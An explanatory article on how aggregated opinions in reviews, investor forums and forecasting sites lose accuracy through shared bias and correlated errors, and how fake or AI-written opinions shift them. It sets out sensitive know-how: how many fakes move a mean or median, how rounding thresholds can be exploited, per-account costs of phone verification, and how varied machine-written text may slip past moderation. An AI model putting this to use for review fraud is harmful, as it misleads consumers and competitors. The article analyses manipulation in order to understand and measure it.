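# How AI-generated opinions can corrupt reviews, investor forums and forecasts

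## How combining opinions produces information

A crowd-sourced signal is a rating, consensus, probability or price that combines many people's opinions. Examples include a hotel's average star rating, the general mood of an investor forum, and the forecasts on sites such as Metaculus, where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. Another is the price in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. People rely on these signals because different contributors make different mistakes, which partly cancel when their opinions are combined. This works only if the errors are largely independent and do not all lean the same way. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, threaten both conditions. They can produce a plausible review or stock tip at almost no cost, and they give the same advice, with the same mistakes, to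 very many people who mean no harm.

### Galton's ox

The standard example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906. Visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card and wrote on it their guess of an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported that the median, or middle, guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, an error of 0.8 per cent. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected these figures to 1,208 and 1,197, based on Galton's working papers. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton published only after a reader asked for it, matched the true weight of 1,197 to the nearest pound.

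The individual guesses were far less accurate. A quarter were 1,162 pounds or less, another quarter were 1,236 pounds or more, and the standard deviation of all the guesses was about 62 pounds.

There was luck in this, and *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) complains that much of the evidence for wise crowds consists of anecdotes like it. Some of the advantage is plain arithmetic, though. A median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the guesses: if the truth lies above the median, every guess below the median is further away. For the mean there is an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 and that Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, restate:

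(mean − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − mean)²

The last term is the spread of the guesses. It cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of the individual guesses. The difference between the two is exactly the spread, so averaging gains nothing if everyone writes down the same number. In Plymouth, the average squared error and the spread were both about 3,800 (62 squared), so the mean's squared error was close to zero.

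Even though the identity holds, the mean can be less accurate than most members. If nine people guess 100 correctly and a tenth guesses 200, the mean is 110, so nine of the ten did better. The median is still 100. Accuracy therefore depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns individual opinions into one signal. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that a few entries of zero or a million pounds would not have changed Galton's median.

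### What error to expect from an average

Galton could check his crowd against the butcher's scales. Anyone who has to use an average before the answer is known needs a model of how people go wrong. Suppose N people each report the truth, plus a bias b that they all share, plus an error of their own that is zero on average and has variance σ². Suppose also that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, which is the degree to which they err on the same questions in the same direction. The expected squared error of their mean is then

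b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The bracket comes from the variance of the sum of N such errors, which is made up of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Taking the mean divides this total by N². Ueda and Nakano published the general version in 1996, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) gives the version used here, for contributors who are statistically alike.

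The b² term is error that everyone shares on every question. If all visitors to livestock shows forget how much weight an ox loses in dressing, they will guess too high for every ox. The σ²ρ term is error that people share on one question but that changes direction from question to question. For example, they may all have read a newspaper column that overestimates this ox and will underestimate the next. The remaining term, σ²(1 − ρ)/N, is private error, and it is the only one that shrinks as more people join.

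If a crowd of 787 people, the size of Galton's, makes independent, unbiased guesses with a standard deviation (σ) of 62 pounds, its mean typically misses by about 2 pounds. A correlation (ρ) of only 0.1 between their errors raises the typical miss to 20 pounds. If the guessers are independent but share a bias of 30 pounds, the mean misses by about 30 pounds, whether the crowd has 787 people or a million.

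A shared bias and a correlated error can't be told apart from the crowd's estimates on a single question, because both shift the whole crowd and leave its spread looking ordinary. Separating them takes many questions whose correct answers eventually become known.

A flawed crowd may still be the best source available. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) compared the expected squared error of a crowd with that of a randomly chosen member, allowing for both bias and correlation. The crowd's error was rarely larger. They also re-analysed a sports betting experiment in which the experimenters had manipulated the bettors' information to make them more biased. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it was still more accurate than the individuals in it. An advantage over a random reviewer matters less to someone choosing a hotel, who wants to know whether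 the rating is right.

### The effective number of opinions

There is a handier way to express the cost of correlation. An average of n independent opinions has variance σ²/n. Set that equal to σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N], solve for n, and the result is the effective number of opinions, the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

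For 100 people with ρ = 0.1 this is 100/10.9, or about 9. With ρ = 0.5 it is 100/50.5, or about 2.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N gives 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). However large N becomes, the bottom never falls below ρ, so the effective number has a ceiling of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, going from a hundred people to a thousand adds the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) works out such limits for sources of many kinds and calls the upper bounds "remarkably low".

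Real crowds have correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would limit even an enormous crowd to the equivalent of three to ten independent opinions. Spiro also measured a correlation of 0.77 between three older language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested the limit directly by letting copies of one small language model trade against each other. The effective number of independent opinions stayed at about 1.4 when the number of copies rose from 5 to 40.

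The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of people, but real crowds come in clusters. If everyone's σ is the same, the average correlation over all pairs can be used as ρ. The formula also leaves out b, the shared bias. If reviewers share a bias of half a star and each also errs independently by about one star, the average of a hundred reviews is typically off by 0.51 stars, and the average of a million by 0.50.

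### Majority votes

The classic result for yes-or-no questions is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the (odd) number of voters, and its probability of being right approaches 1. When voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a group of three and about 98 per cent in a group of 101. Dietrich and List extend the theorem to numerical estimates combined by a median, but describe its assumptions, including independence, as "very unrealistic".

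Keeping voters apart does not make them independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but does not remove influences that the voters share. Jurors who all hear the same lying witness will tend to be wrong together, even if they never speak to each other.

According to Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the large-crowd result still holds for correlated voters if the average covariance between them is small enough. To illustrate the limit, suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time when thinking alone, but copies a shared adviser with probability c. The adviser is also right 60 per cent of the time. When the adviser is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.6(1 − c), which is less than one half if c is greater than one sixth. The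 majority of a very large crowd is then right when the adviser is right and wrong when the adviser is wrong, so it is correct 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter.

The correlation between two voters in this model is c², which is only 0.03 at the tipping point. By the formula for averages, such a crowd would still be equivalent to 36 independent opinions, and 36 independent voters of this quality would be right nearly nine times in ten. A fairly high effective number of opinions therefore does not protect a majority vote when the correlation comes from a single source. Pivato reports a related 2004 result by Dietrich and List: if all voters draw on a few unreliable sources, even a huge electorate cannot be more reliable than those sources.

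### What the four kinds of signal combine

Review sites combine scores from people who have supposedly used the product, usually with some form of average. No later event shows whether a restaurant deserved 4.3 stars, and because diners have different tastes, a true score may not exist. Investor forums have no fixed rule for combining posts. Readers form an impression, or software counts optimistic and pessimistic messages. Later company results and share prices are an unreliable test of those opinions, because prices move for many reasons and the posts may themselves have moved them.

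Forecasting polls have much clearer rules for combining and checking opinions than reviews or investor forums do. Contributors submit probabilities, and Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its staff later resolve each question as yes or no using criteria written in advance. A prediction market combines trades, so traders who stake more money have more influence on the price, and those who have been right have more to stake. The contracts pay out according to whether the event happens.

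Nobody can estimate b and ρ until the answers are known. A forecasting site can use hundreds of resolved questions to find forecasters whose errors moved together, then adjust their weights. A review site has no such record, so it can't distinguish three hundred five-star reviews that share one mistake from three hundred that don't.

### Three ways in which machine-written text does damage

A *synthetic opinion* is one that a language model wrote and someone presents as a person's own. A *fake opinion* is one that someone posts to mislead others about who holds it or what experience lies behind it. Either can exist without the other. A restaurant owner who pays a student to write praise without a language model has bought fake opinions that aren't synthetic. A guest who has a chatbot tidy up an honest complaint has posted a synthetic opinion, but this doesn't make the average rating less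 accurate if the star score is the guest's own. Independence is a separate matter, since people who read the same newspaper have correlated errors even when nobody uses a language model or deceives anyone.

Fake opinions do damage mainly through the bias term b. Whoever pays for them wants to move the combined opinion in a particular direction, so their errors all lean that way and do not cancel. A larger crowd doesn't reduce this bias if the fakes remain the same share of it. Language models make it cheaper to produce enough fakes to maintain that share.

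People who sincerely consult the same chatbot before they rate, post or forecast can raise ρ, like the voters with the common adviser. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot made people's choices converge, though 82.3 per cent of the experts surveyed had expected otherwise. Convergence does no harm if the choices are good, so the experiment suggests that chatbots may raise ρ but doesn't measure it.

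Advice from a good model also makes each person more accurate, which can offset the harm from making their errors more alike. For a large crowd without bias, the squared error of the average is close to σ²ρ, where σ² is the variance of each person's error and ρ is the correlation between people's errors. The average therefore improves only if σ² falls by a larger factor than ρ rises. Suppose a chatbot halves everyone's σ² and raises ρ from 0.1 to 0.5. Each contributor becomes more accurate, so none of them would notice a problem, but the squared error of the average is two and a half times what it was. To break even, σ² would have to fall to a fifth of its old value.

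Suspicion does harm even where the opinions are sound, because people give them too little weight. Suppose a shopper's own guess about a hotel has an error variance of 1, in squared stars, and the shopper believes that the posted rating has an error variance of 0.1. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the rating a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent. The shopper then hears that machine-written fakes are everywhere and assumes that they could shift a rating by about one star either way. This raises the shopper's estimate of the rating's error variance to 1.1 and cuts its weight to 48 per cent, even if the hotel has never had a fake review.

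## How fake opinions move an aggregate, and what they cost

The number of fake reviews needed to lift a hotel's rating depends on how the site combines ratings and how many honest reviews the hotel already has. Whether anyone tries depends on the price of each fake review and how many the site will delete. Later guests can add to the distortion, because those who see the distorted rating before posting their own tend to rate closer to it.

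### Moving a mean

Suppose n honest reviews average μ stars and someone adds m fakes that all give v stars. The new average is (nμ + mv)/(n + m). Setting this equal to a target T and solving for m gives

m = n(T − μ)/(v − T)

To lift the average of 200 reviews from 3.6 stars to 4.0, the owner needs 200 × 0.4/1 = 80 five-star fakes. With only 20 reviews at the same average, the owner needs 8. The number of fakes needed rises in proportion to the number of existing reviews, so the ratings of new and thinly reviewed items are the easiest to move.

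The denominator, v − T, shrinks as the target gets close to five stars. Lifting the same 200 reviews to 4.5 takes 360 fakes, and lifting them to 4.8 takes 1,200. Lowering a good rating takes far fewer fakes than raising it. If a competitor has 200 reviews averaging 4.5, 26 one-star fakes cut the average to 4.1, but raising it by the same 0.4 stars would take 800 five-star fakes.

Rounding can make a tiny change look large. Suppose a site shows ratings to the nearest half star. An item with 200 reviews averaging 3.74 appears as 3.5, and two five-star fakes take it past 3.75, so that it appears as 4. An item averaging exactly 3.5 would need 40 fakes to do the same, so rounding helps only items near a threshold. A few fakes can also change a ranking. If two restaurants have 200 reviews each and average 4.20 and 4.21, three five-star fakes for the lower one will swap their places.

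### Moving a median

A median, as in Galton's contest, depends only on how many entries lie on each side of it. Suppose 100 honest people forecast the chance of an event, and someone adds 20 fake forecasts of 100 per cent. The middle of the 120 forecasts lies between the 60th and the 61st, counting from the lowest. Both are honest, because all the fakes are at the top. The fakes have moved the median only from the 50th percentile of the honest forecasts to the 60th.

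In general, m fakes on one side of n honest forecasts move the median to the honest percentile 50(1 + m/n), as long as m is less than n. Once the fakes outnumber the honest forecasts, they determine the median. The table assumes that the honest forecasts follow a bell curve centred on 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Fakes of 100% added to 100 honest forecasts | Mean | Median |
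|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 66.4% |
| 110 | 76.2% | 100% |

In the last row the median is much worse than the mean. Metaculus uses a weighted median, which fakes can control once they hold half of the total weight, whatever their share of the forecasters.

A median also protects poorly against fake opinions when honest opinions leave a gap around the middle. Star ratings always leave gaps because people give whole stars. Suppose 48 of 100 honest guests give five stars, and most of the rest give four. The median is four, but adding five fake five-star reviews raises it to five.

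In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found that a few extreme answers can distort a mean, although they had not set out to test this. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many assaults the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The answer was 9,272. The students' mean estimate was 135,051, because a few guesses were enormous. Their median estimate of 4,000 was closer but still 57 per cent too low, because most of the students guessed too low. The researchers also had to exclude four "fun moves", in which participants entered absurdly large numbers, in some cases to see how much they could raise the group's average.

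### How a fake changes later honest opinions

So far the honest opinions have stayed fixed. On most sites, though, people see the existing ratings before adding their own.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how a fake vote affects later votes on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments an up vote, a down vote or no vote. Users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them more than 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*. A single artificial up vote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25 per cent on average. Because the artificial votes were assigned at random, differences in comment quality can't explain the effect.

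Artificial down votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further down votes, but more users corrected them with up votes. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that herding also varied by subject, appearing under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. In the same article, Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence, asked whether the kindness towards down-voted comments was peculiar to this site. There is good reason to doubt that it would protect a hotel, because readers who have never stayed there can't tell whether a one-star review is unfair, as they can with a down vote on a comment they have just read.

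Herding makes the effect of fake reviews last longer. The hotel with 20 honest reviews and 8 fakes has an average that is 0.4 stars too high. If later guests ignore the posted average, the error shrinks to 0.04 stars by the time the hotel has 280 reviews. If each guest instead moves a fraction w of the way from their own opinion towards the posted average, the error shrinks in proportion to (28/280) raised to the power 1 − w. At 280 reviews, it is still 0.06 stars if w is a fifth and 0.13 stars if w is a half. These values of w are only illustrations, because votes on comments don't translate directly into stars.

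The Zurich experiment measured the same pull on questions whose answers could be checked. The students, in groups of 12, answered each of six questions five times and earned cash for estimates close to the truth. For two questions they learned nothing about each other's answers, for another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two they saw everyone's estimates. Estimates converged when students could see what others had estimated, but the group's answer did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates, while the students became more confident.

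A few huge guesses had inflated the average that Lorenz and colleagues showed to the students, and those who saw it raised their estimates. This happened to bring the group slightly closer to the truth, because the typical estimate had been too low. An artificially inflated average on a review site pulls honest guests' ratings upwards in the same way, but there is no reason to expect this to make them more accurate.

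Other researchers dispute how harmful it is to see other people's estimates. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the Zurich result surprising, because in earlier work feedback, either as statistics or as arguments, had improved accuracy. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They concluded that the effect depends on how people's first estimates are distributed, together with how far a few people dominate the network. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that seeing others' votes helps if everyone has already voted independently, but otherwise does harm. Most review sites use the harmful order, because they show the average first.

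### Hiding the consensus at Estimize

The best field test of hiding other people's opinions comes from Estimize, a website where professionals, students and other volunteers forecast companies' earnings and the site averages their forecasts into a consensus. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) first used the site's logs to see who had looked at other users' forecasts before making their own. For each of 2,127 earnings announcements, they compared the average forecast of those who had looked with that of those who hadn't. Individually, the forecasters who had looked were more accurate in 54 per cent of cases, but the average of those who hadn't looked was more accurate 59 per cent of the time, because their forecasts were more diverse.

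People who don't look at others' forecasts may differ from people who do, so Da and Huang persuaded Estimize to run an experiment in 2015. For randomly selected stocks and users, the site hid the other users' forecasts and the Estimize consensus, but still showed the Wall Street consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who saw the normal page. The blind forecasts were again slightly less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, while a simple sign test gives about 0.02, which still favours hiding the forecasts but much less strongly.

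The same users also revised their forecasts after the site restored the page. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average blind forecast was clearly better than the average revised forecast for ten stocks and clearly worse for two.

In November 2015 Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from users until they had made their own. Its consensus had previously been more accurate than Wall Street's 56.67 per cent of the time, and this rose to 64.11 per cent in the following year. The comparison isn't randomised, but it covers the same 1,641 stocks before and after the change. The gain was largest for companies with ten forecasts or fewer (from 54.85 to 64.24 per cent) and smallest for those with more than 30 (from 62.38 to 66.67 per cent). Independence therefore helped most where there were few forecasts, and fake reviews similarly do the most harm to hotels with few reviews.

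Da and Huang did not study fake forecasts. Hiding the consensus until users submit their own forecasts would stop honest users from copying a fake first, though the fake would still count in the average. Their data also suggest that a well-known account would be more useful to a manipulator than a new one. When users whose forecasts were often viewed went above or below the consensus, the final consensus moved in the same direction, although these users were no more accurate than anyone else.

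### What an attack costs

The cost of getting m fake opinions to stay on a site is roughly

m(text + account + proof)/(1 − removal rate)

The bracket is the total cost of writing one fake, getting an account to post it from, and producing any proof of purchase the site requires. The removal rate is the share of fakes the site deletes. If the site deletes half, the attacker has to post twice as many to keep the same number online.

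AI-generated text costs little. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists OpenAI's July 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini as $0.00015 per thousand tokens of input and $0.0006 per thousand tokens of output. A token is a word or part of a word, and a 150-word review takes about 200 tokens. With 500 tokens of instructions for each review, a dollar would pay for about 5,000 reviews.

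Most platforms ask anyone opening an account to confirm a phone number with a texted code, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The worldwide average was $0.12 for Amazon, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices varied more by country. In the year to July 2025, an average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier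 to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

Buying a verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. At 21 per cent, a buyer needs almost five attempts per account on average.

Attackers can lower the cost of each fake account by using one phone number for several accounts. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect on defences that assume a separate number for each account. If a number costs K and can serve s accounts, and each account has further costs of c, then the cost per account falls from K + c to K/s + c when every number is fully used. With a 50-cent number, five accounts per number and 5 cents of other costs, it falls from 55 cents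 to 15. Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that assuming one number per account overstates the cost of an attack by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The lowest reported price for a verified account was below the cost of giving each account its own number.

**Proof** is the cost of making a fake look like a real customer's opinion. On a site that accepts reviews from anyone, it is zero. If the site requires a confirmed purchase, it is whatever the buyer loses on the transaction, which depends on the product and how much of the money returns to the seller. A review of a hotel stay costs much more to fake than a review of a cheap phone case.

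The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence buys fake engagement for its own posts every year or so to see how platforms respond. The latest test, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), identified about 30,000 fake accounts on seven platforms. Five weeks after the purchase, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4 per cent of them, up from 13 per cent in the 2024 test. The rate was lowest on TikTok, at 4 per cent, and highest on the Russian network VKontakte, at 96 per cent. X removed 82 per cent.

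Deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete what it posted. On VKontakte, about 70 per cent of the purchased engagement remained after four weeks. The removal rate in the formula therefore has to count deleted opinions rather than deleted accounts. The speed of removal also matters, because a fake opinion can influence honest contributors for as long as it stays up.

The share of fakes caught is harder to find for review sites. Trustpilot, a large site for business reviews, removes about 6 per cent of all its reviews as fake, as Lerman and colleagues note, but nobody outside the site knows how many of the reviews people submit are fake. Assuming the site deletes only fakes, it catches three quarters of them if 8 per cent of submitted reviews are fake, but fewer than a third if 20 per cent are.

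### Whether accounts are the bottleneck

A common argument is that language models change little by making text cheap, because an attacker still needs accounts to post it from. Roozenbeek calls fake accounts' dependence on phone numbers and SIM cards a "choke point". To test the argument, the table applies the cost formula to the 80 surviving fakes that raise the average of 200 reviews from 3.6 to 4.0 stars. It assumes that an account costs $0.12, that a person would charge $1 to write a convincing review, and that proof of purchase costs $10 where the site requires it.

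| Proof of purchase | Share of fakes removed | Person writes | Model writes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $179 | $19 | 89% |
| None | 90% | $896 | $96 | 89% |
| $10 | 50% | $1,779 | $1,619 | 9% |
| $10 | 90% | $8,896 | $8,096 | 9% |

The argument that cheap text barely changes the cost of faking opinions is right for sites that require a purchase, since the faker still has to pay for the product. It is wrong for sites that require no proof, where a new account costs only 12 cents and cheaper text makes a big difference to the total.

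Accounts with an established audience cost far more than new ones. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one marketplace, at an average asking price of about $14,400. Some of those prices were plainly inflated, but the 1,590 transactions with public amounts still averaged about $730, thousands of times the price of a new account. On an investor forum, where readers may pay attention to who is posting, buying a reputation could cost far more than writing the posts.

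Crude comments were cheap even without savings from generating tailored text. The NATO centre's researchers paid €121 for 17,442 comments on their advertisements, or less than one cent each. A detailed review that has to fool both readers and the site would more realistically cost a dollar from a human writer. People can also be hired for the tasks that software can't do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid tasks, and found a median price of $25 per worker. The median for manipulating social media was $1, though based on only five listings.

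The stronger reason to worry about language models is that they could lower the removal rate. Cutting it from 90 to 50 per cent makes every attack in the table five times cheaper, whether or not the site asks for proof. A model could write each review differently, so that moderators can't link the fakes by their wording, and run accounts that chat about other things and reply to people. Variety matters because a site that recognises one fake may delete the whole batch, and then posting more of the same doesn't help.

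There is some evidence that this is happening. An analysis by the company Cyabra for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describes accounts that use AI-generated text and images to blend into existing conversations, whereas older spam accounts relied on volume. The University of Cambridge cites a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Neither source compares the removal rate of such accounts with that of ordinary ones, which would settle the question. The NATO centre's test gives some reason for optimism, since platforms removed a larger share of fake accounts in 2025 than in any earlier round, and the price of accounts had risen since 2024. But it tested mass-market services, many of whose accounts were recycled spam bots, so it is weak evidence about carefully tailored fakes.

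An indirect clue comes from Trustpilot, where unverified reviews in 2023 and 2024 became slightly more negative than verified ones in the week after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. Lerman and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the new models. That is plausible because a review already costs a fraction of a cent to write, so a further price cut saves an attacker almost nothing, whereas a better model may get more fakes past the site's filters.

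## Fake reviews of products and businesses

Businesses bought fake reviews long before language models could write them, and economists had already learned a good deal about which businesses do it and what they gain. Newer evidence from Trustpilot covers what changes when better models come out, and it is harder to interpret.

### Who buys fake reviews

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months, which made fake reviews much more expensive. The researchers expected independent hotels with small owners to post the most fake reviews, because a company with many hotels has more reputation to lose.

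They estimated that such a hotel had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to one had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews, 30 of them with one or two stars. The six negative fakes would change a hotel's average rating more than the seven positive ones. For a hotel with 120 honest reviews averaging four stars, six one-star fakes would lower the average by 0.14 stars, while seven five-star fakes would raise it by 0.06.

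The estimates depend on whether the gap between TripAdvisor's and Expedia's reviews is wider for some kinds of hotel than for others. It therefore doesn't matter if TripAdvisor's users are harder to please than Expedia's, or if hotels with neighbours differ from hotels without. The estimates would be wrong if the two sites' users had different tastes in hotel ownership or location. They also leave out any faking that chains and independent hotels do equally.

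Restaurants follow a similar pattern. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Luca and Zervas studied reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16 per cent of its restaurant reviews. Independent restaurants, those with low ratings and those with close competitors had more filtered reviews. When the study was still a draft, the public radio station WUWF (2013) reported that Luca was surprised to find that faking depended on competition and incentives and had nothing to do with ethics. Filtered reviews are only a proxy for fakes, and Yelp's software might filter out more genuine reviews from small restaurants' customers. But the hotel study found more faking by independent businesses without using a filter.

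*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) documents how Amazon sellers buy reviews through private Facebook groups. Over nine months, research assistants joined these groups and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. On a typical day they found 23 groups, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews each. A recruit bought the product on Amazon, usually waited ten days, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of the products, sellers also offered a commission, averaging $6.24. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes much the same trade in Amazon and Google reviews, still conducted through Facebook.

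Amazon labelled the recruits' reviews as verified purchases because the recruits had bought the products. Sellers also insisted on American accounts with a history of reviews. Machine-written text would save these sellers little, because they would still need real purchases and established accounts.

The products had slightly higher ratings than comparable ones, although earlier fake reviews may have raised them. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon, and sales had typically been falling before the seller began recruiting reviewers. Almost none were from well-known brands.

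### What the fakes did for sales

In the two weeks after recruitment began, the products received 56 per cent more reviews a week than before, and the average new rating rose by 0.11 stars. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. The gain in ratings disappeared within two to four weeks, but the products still had a better sales rank after more than a month.

Sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the fake reviews may not explain all of the increase in sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought fake reviews just before the deletions didn't get the usual increase in reviews, but were otherwise similar to the rest. Their sales rank improved less, which shows that the fake reviews themselves raised sales.

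Amazon deleted 43 per cent of the reviews on products whose sellers had bought fake ones, compared with 23 per cent on competing products. The deletions took more than 100 days on average, while half of the campaigns to recruit reviewers lasted six days or less. Most sellers had therefore gained the extra sales well before Amazon acted.

### Trustpilot after new models

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover studied Trustpilot by comparing reviews that are easy to fake with reviews that are hard to fake, an idea taken from the hotel study. They didn't try to identify AI-written reviews, which neither people nor software can do reliably. They collected 13.8 million reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024, and listed ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices, released a model, or both. For each date, they compared the seven days before with the seven days after, excluding the day itself. About 2.8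 million reviews fell within these windows.

Verified reviews, which Trustpilot has linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, served as the control group. The estimated effect is

(change in unverified reviews) − (change in verified reviews)

for the same company. If a company's service gets worse, both kinds of review should suffer, and the difference between them should stay about the same.

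| Change in unverified reviews relative to verified | All ten dates | Four price cuts | Four new models | Two dates with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, in stars | −0.017 | −0.005 | −0.032 | −0.011 |
| Share of one-star reviews, in percentage points | +0.34 | −0.02 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| Share of five-star reviews, in percentage points | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.86 | −0.34 |

Only the changes for all ten dates and for the four new models are statistically significant. Ratings were lowest about three to five days after an event, then recovered. Ratings in verified reviews hardly changed, so the change came from the unverified ones.

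The effects are small. Nobody looking at a company's page would notice a drop of 0.03 stars for a week. But the method detects only sudden changes, so it would have missed AI-written fakes that made up a steady 5 per cent of reviews for the whole two years. It also misses any reviews Trustpilot had already deleted.

The evidence that new models caused the drop is weaker than the number of reviews suggests. The margins of error allow for differences between companies, but all the companies share the same four weeks. Anything else that made unverified reviewers more negative in one of those weeks would have affected thousands of companies together, so the errors are correlated and there are in effect only four observations. The average rating fell after all four releases, which would happen one time in sixteen if rises and falls were equally likely.

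### Attacks on rivals, or something else?

Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that businesses use language models to attack their competitors. A fake complaint could come from anyone, so it is harder to trace than fake praise, which points to the business that benefits. Negative reviews also influence buyers more than positive ones. A detailed, believable complaint is harder to invent than generic praise, so a better model helps more with complaints.

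They also found the largest effects among companies with 50 to 80 reviews (−0.035 stars, though only marginally significant) and among those with more than about 430 (−0.022), with no clear effect in between. One possible explanation is that a few fake reviews can greatly lower the rating of a company with few reviews, while a large company has many customers for rivals to lure away. But other patterns could be explained just as easily. If only mid-sized companies had been affected, one could say that they had the most direct rivals.

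Real customers may instead be using chatbots to write genuine complaints. New models such as GPT-4o also reached the public through ChatGPT, while the price cuts applied only to developers who pay for OpenAI's models by the token. If ordinary customers were using chatbots, reviews would therefore change after new models but not after price cuts. Their complaints would also appear mainly among unverified reviews, since companies tend to invite satisfied customers to leave verified ones.

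This explanation is open to doubt for some reasons. Someone angry about a late parcel could already get help writing a complaint from the previous model. Complaints written with a chatbot would also probably be longer and more alike, but the length and similarity of unverified reviews didn't change measurably. This counts against the attack explanation too, which also involves AI-written text.

Bursts of reviews would be better evidence of an organised campaign, because unconnected customers don't usually all complain on the same day. Days on which a company received between 20 and 99 unverified reviews became slightly more common after new model releases. But the bursts might have been praise, because Lerman and colleagues counted either all ratings together or one-star and five-star reviews combined. When they analysed each release separately, only the one on 18 December 2024 passed their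 check that verified and unverified reviews had been moving in parallel beforehand. That release was a model for live conversation, and it came a week before Christmas, when there are plenty of other reasons for a rush of reviews.

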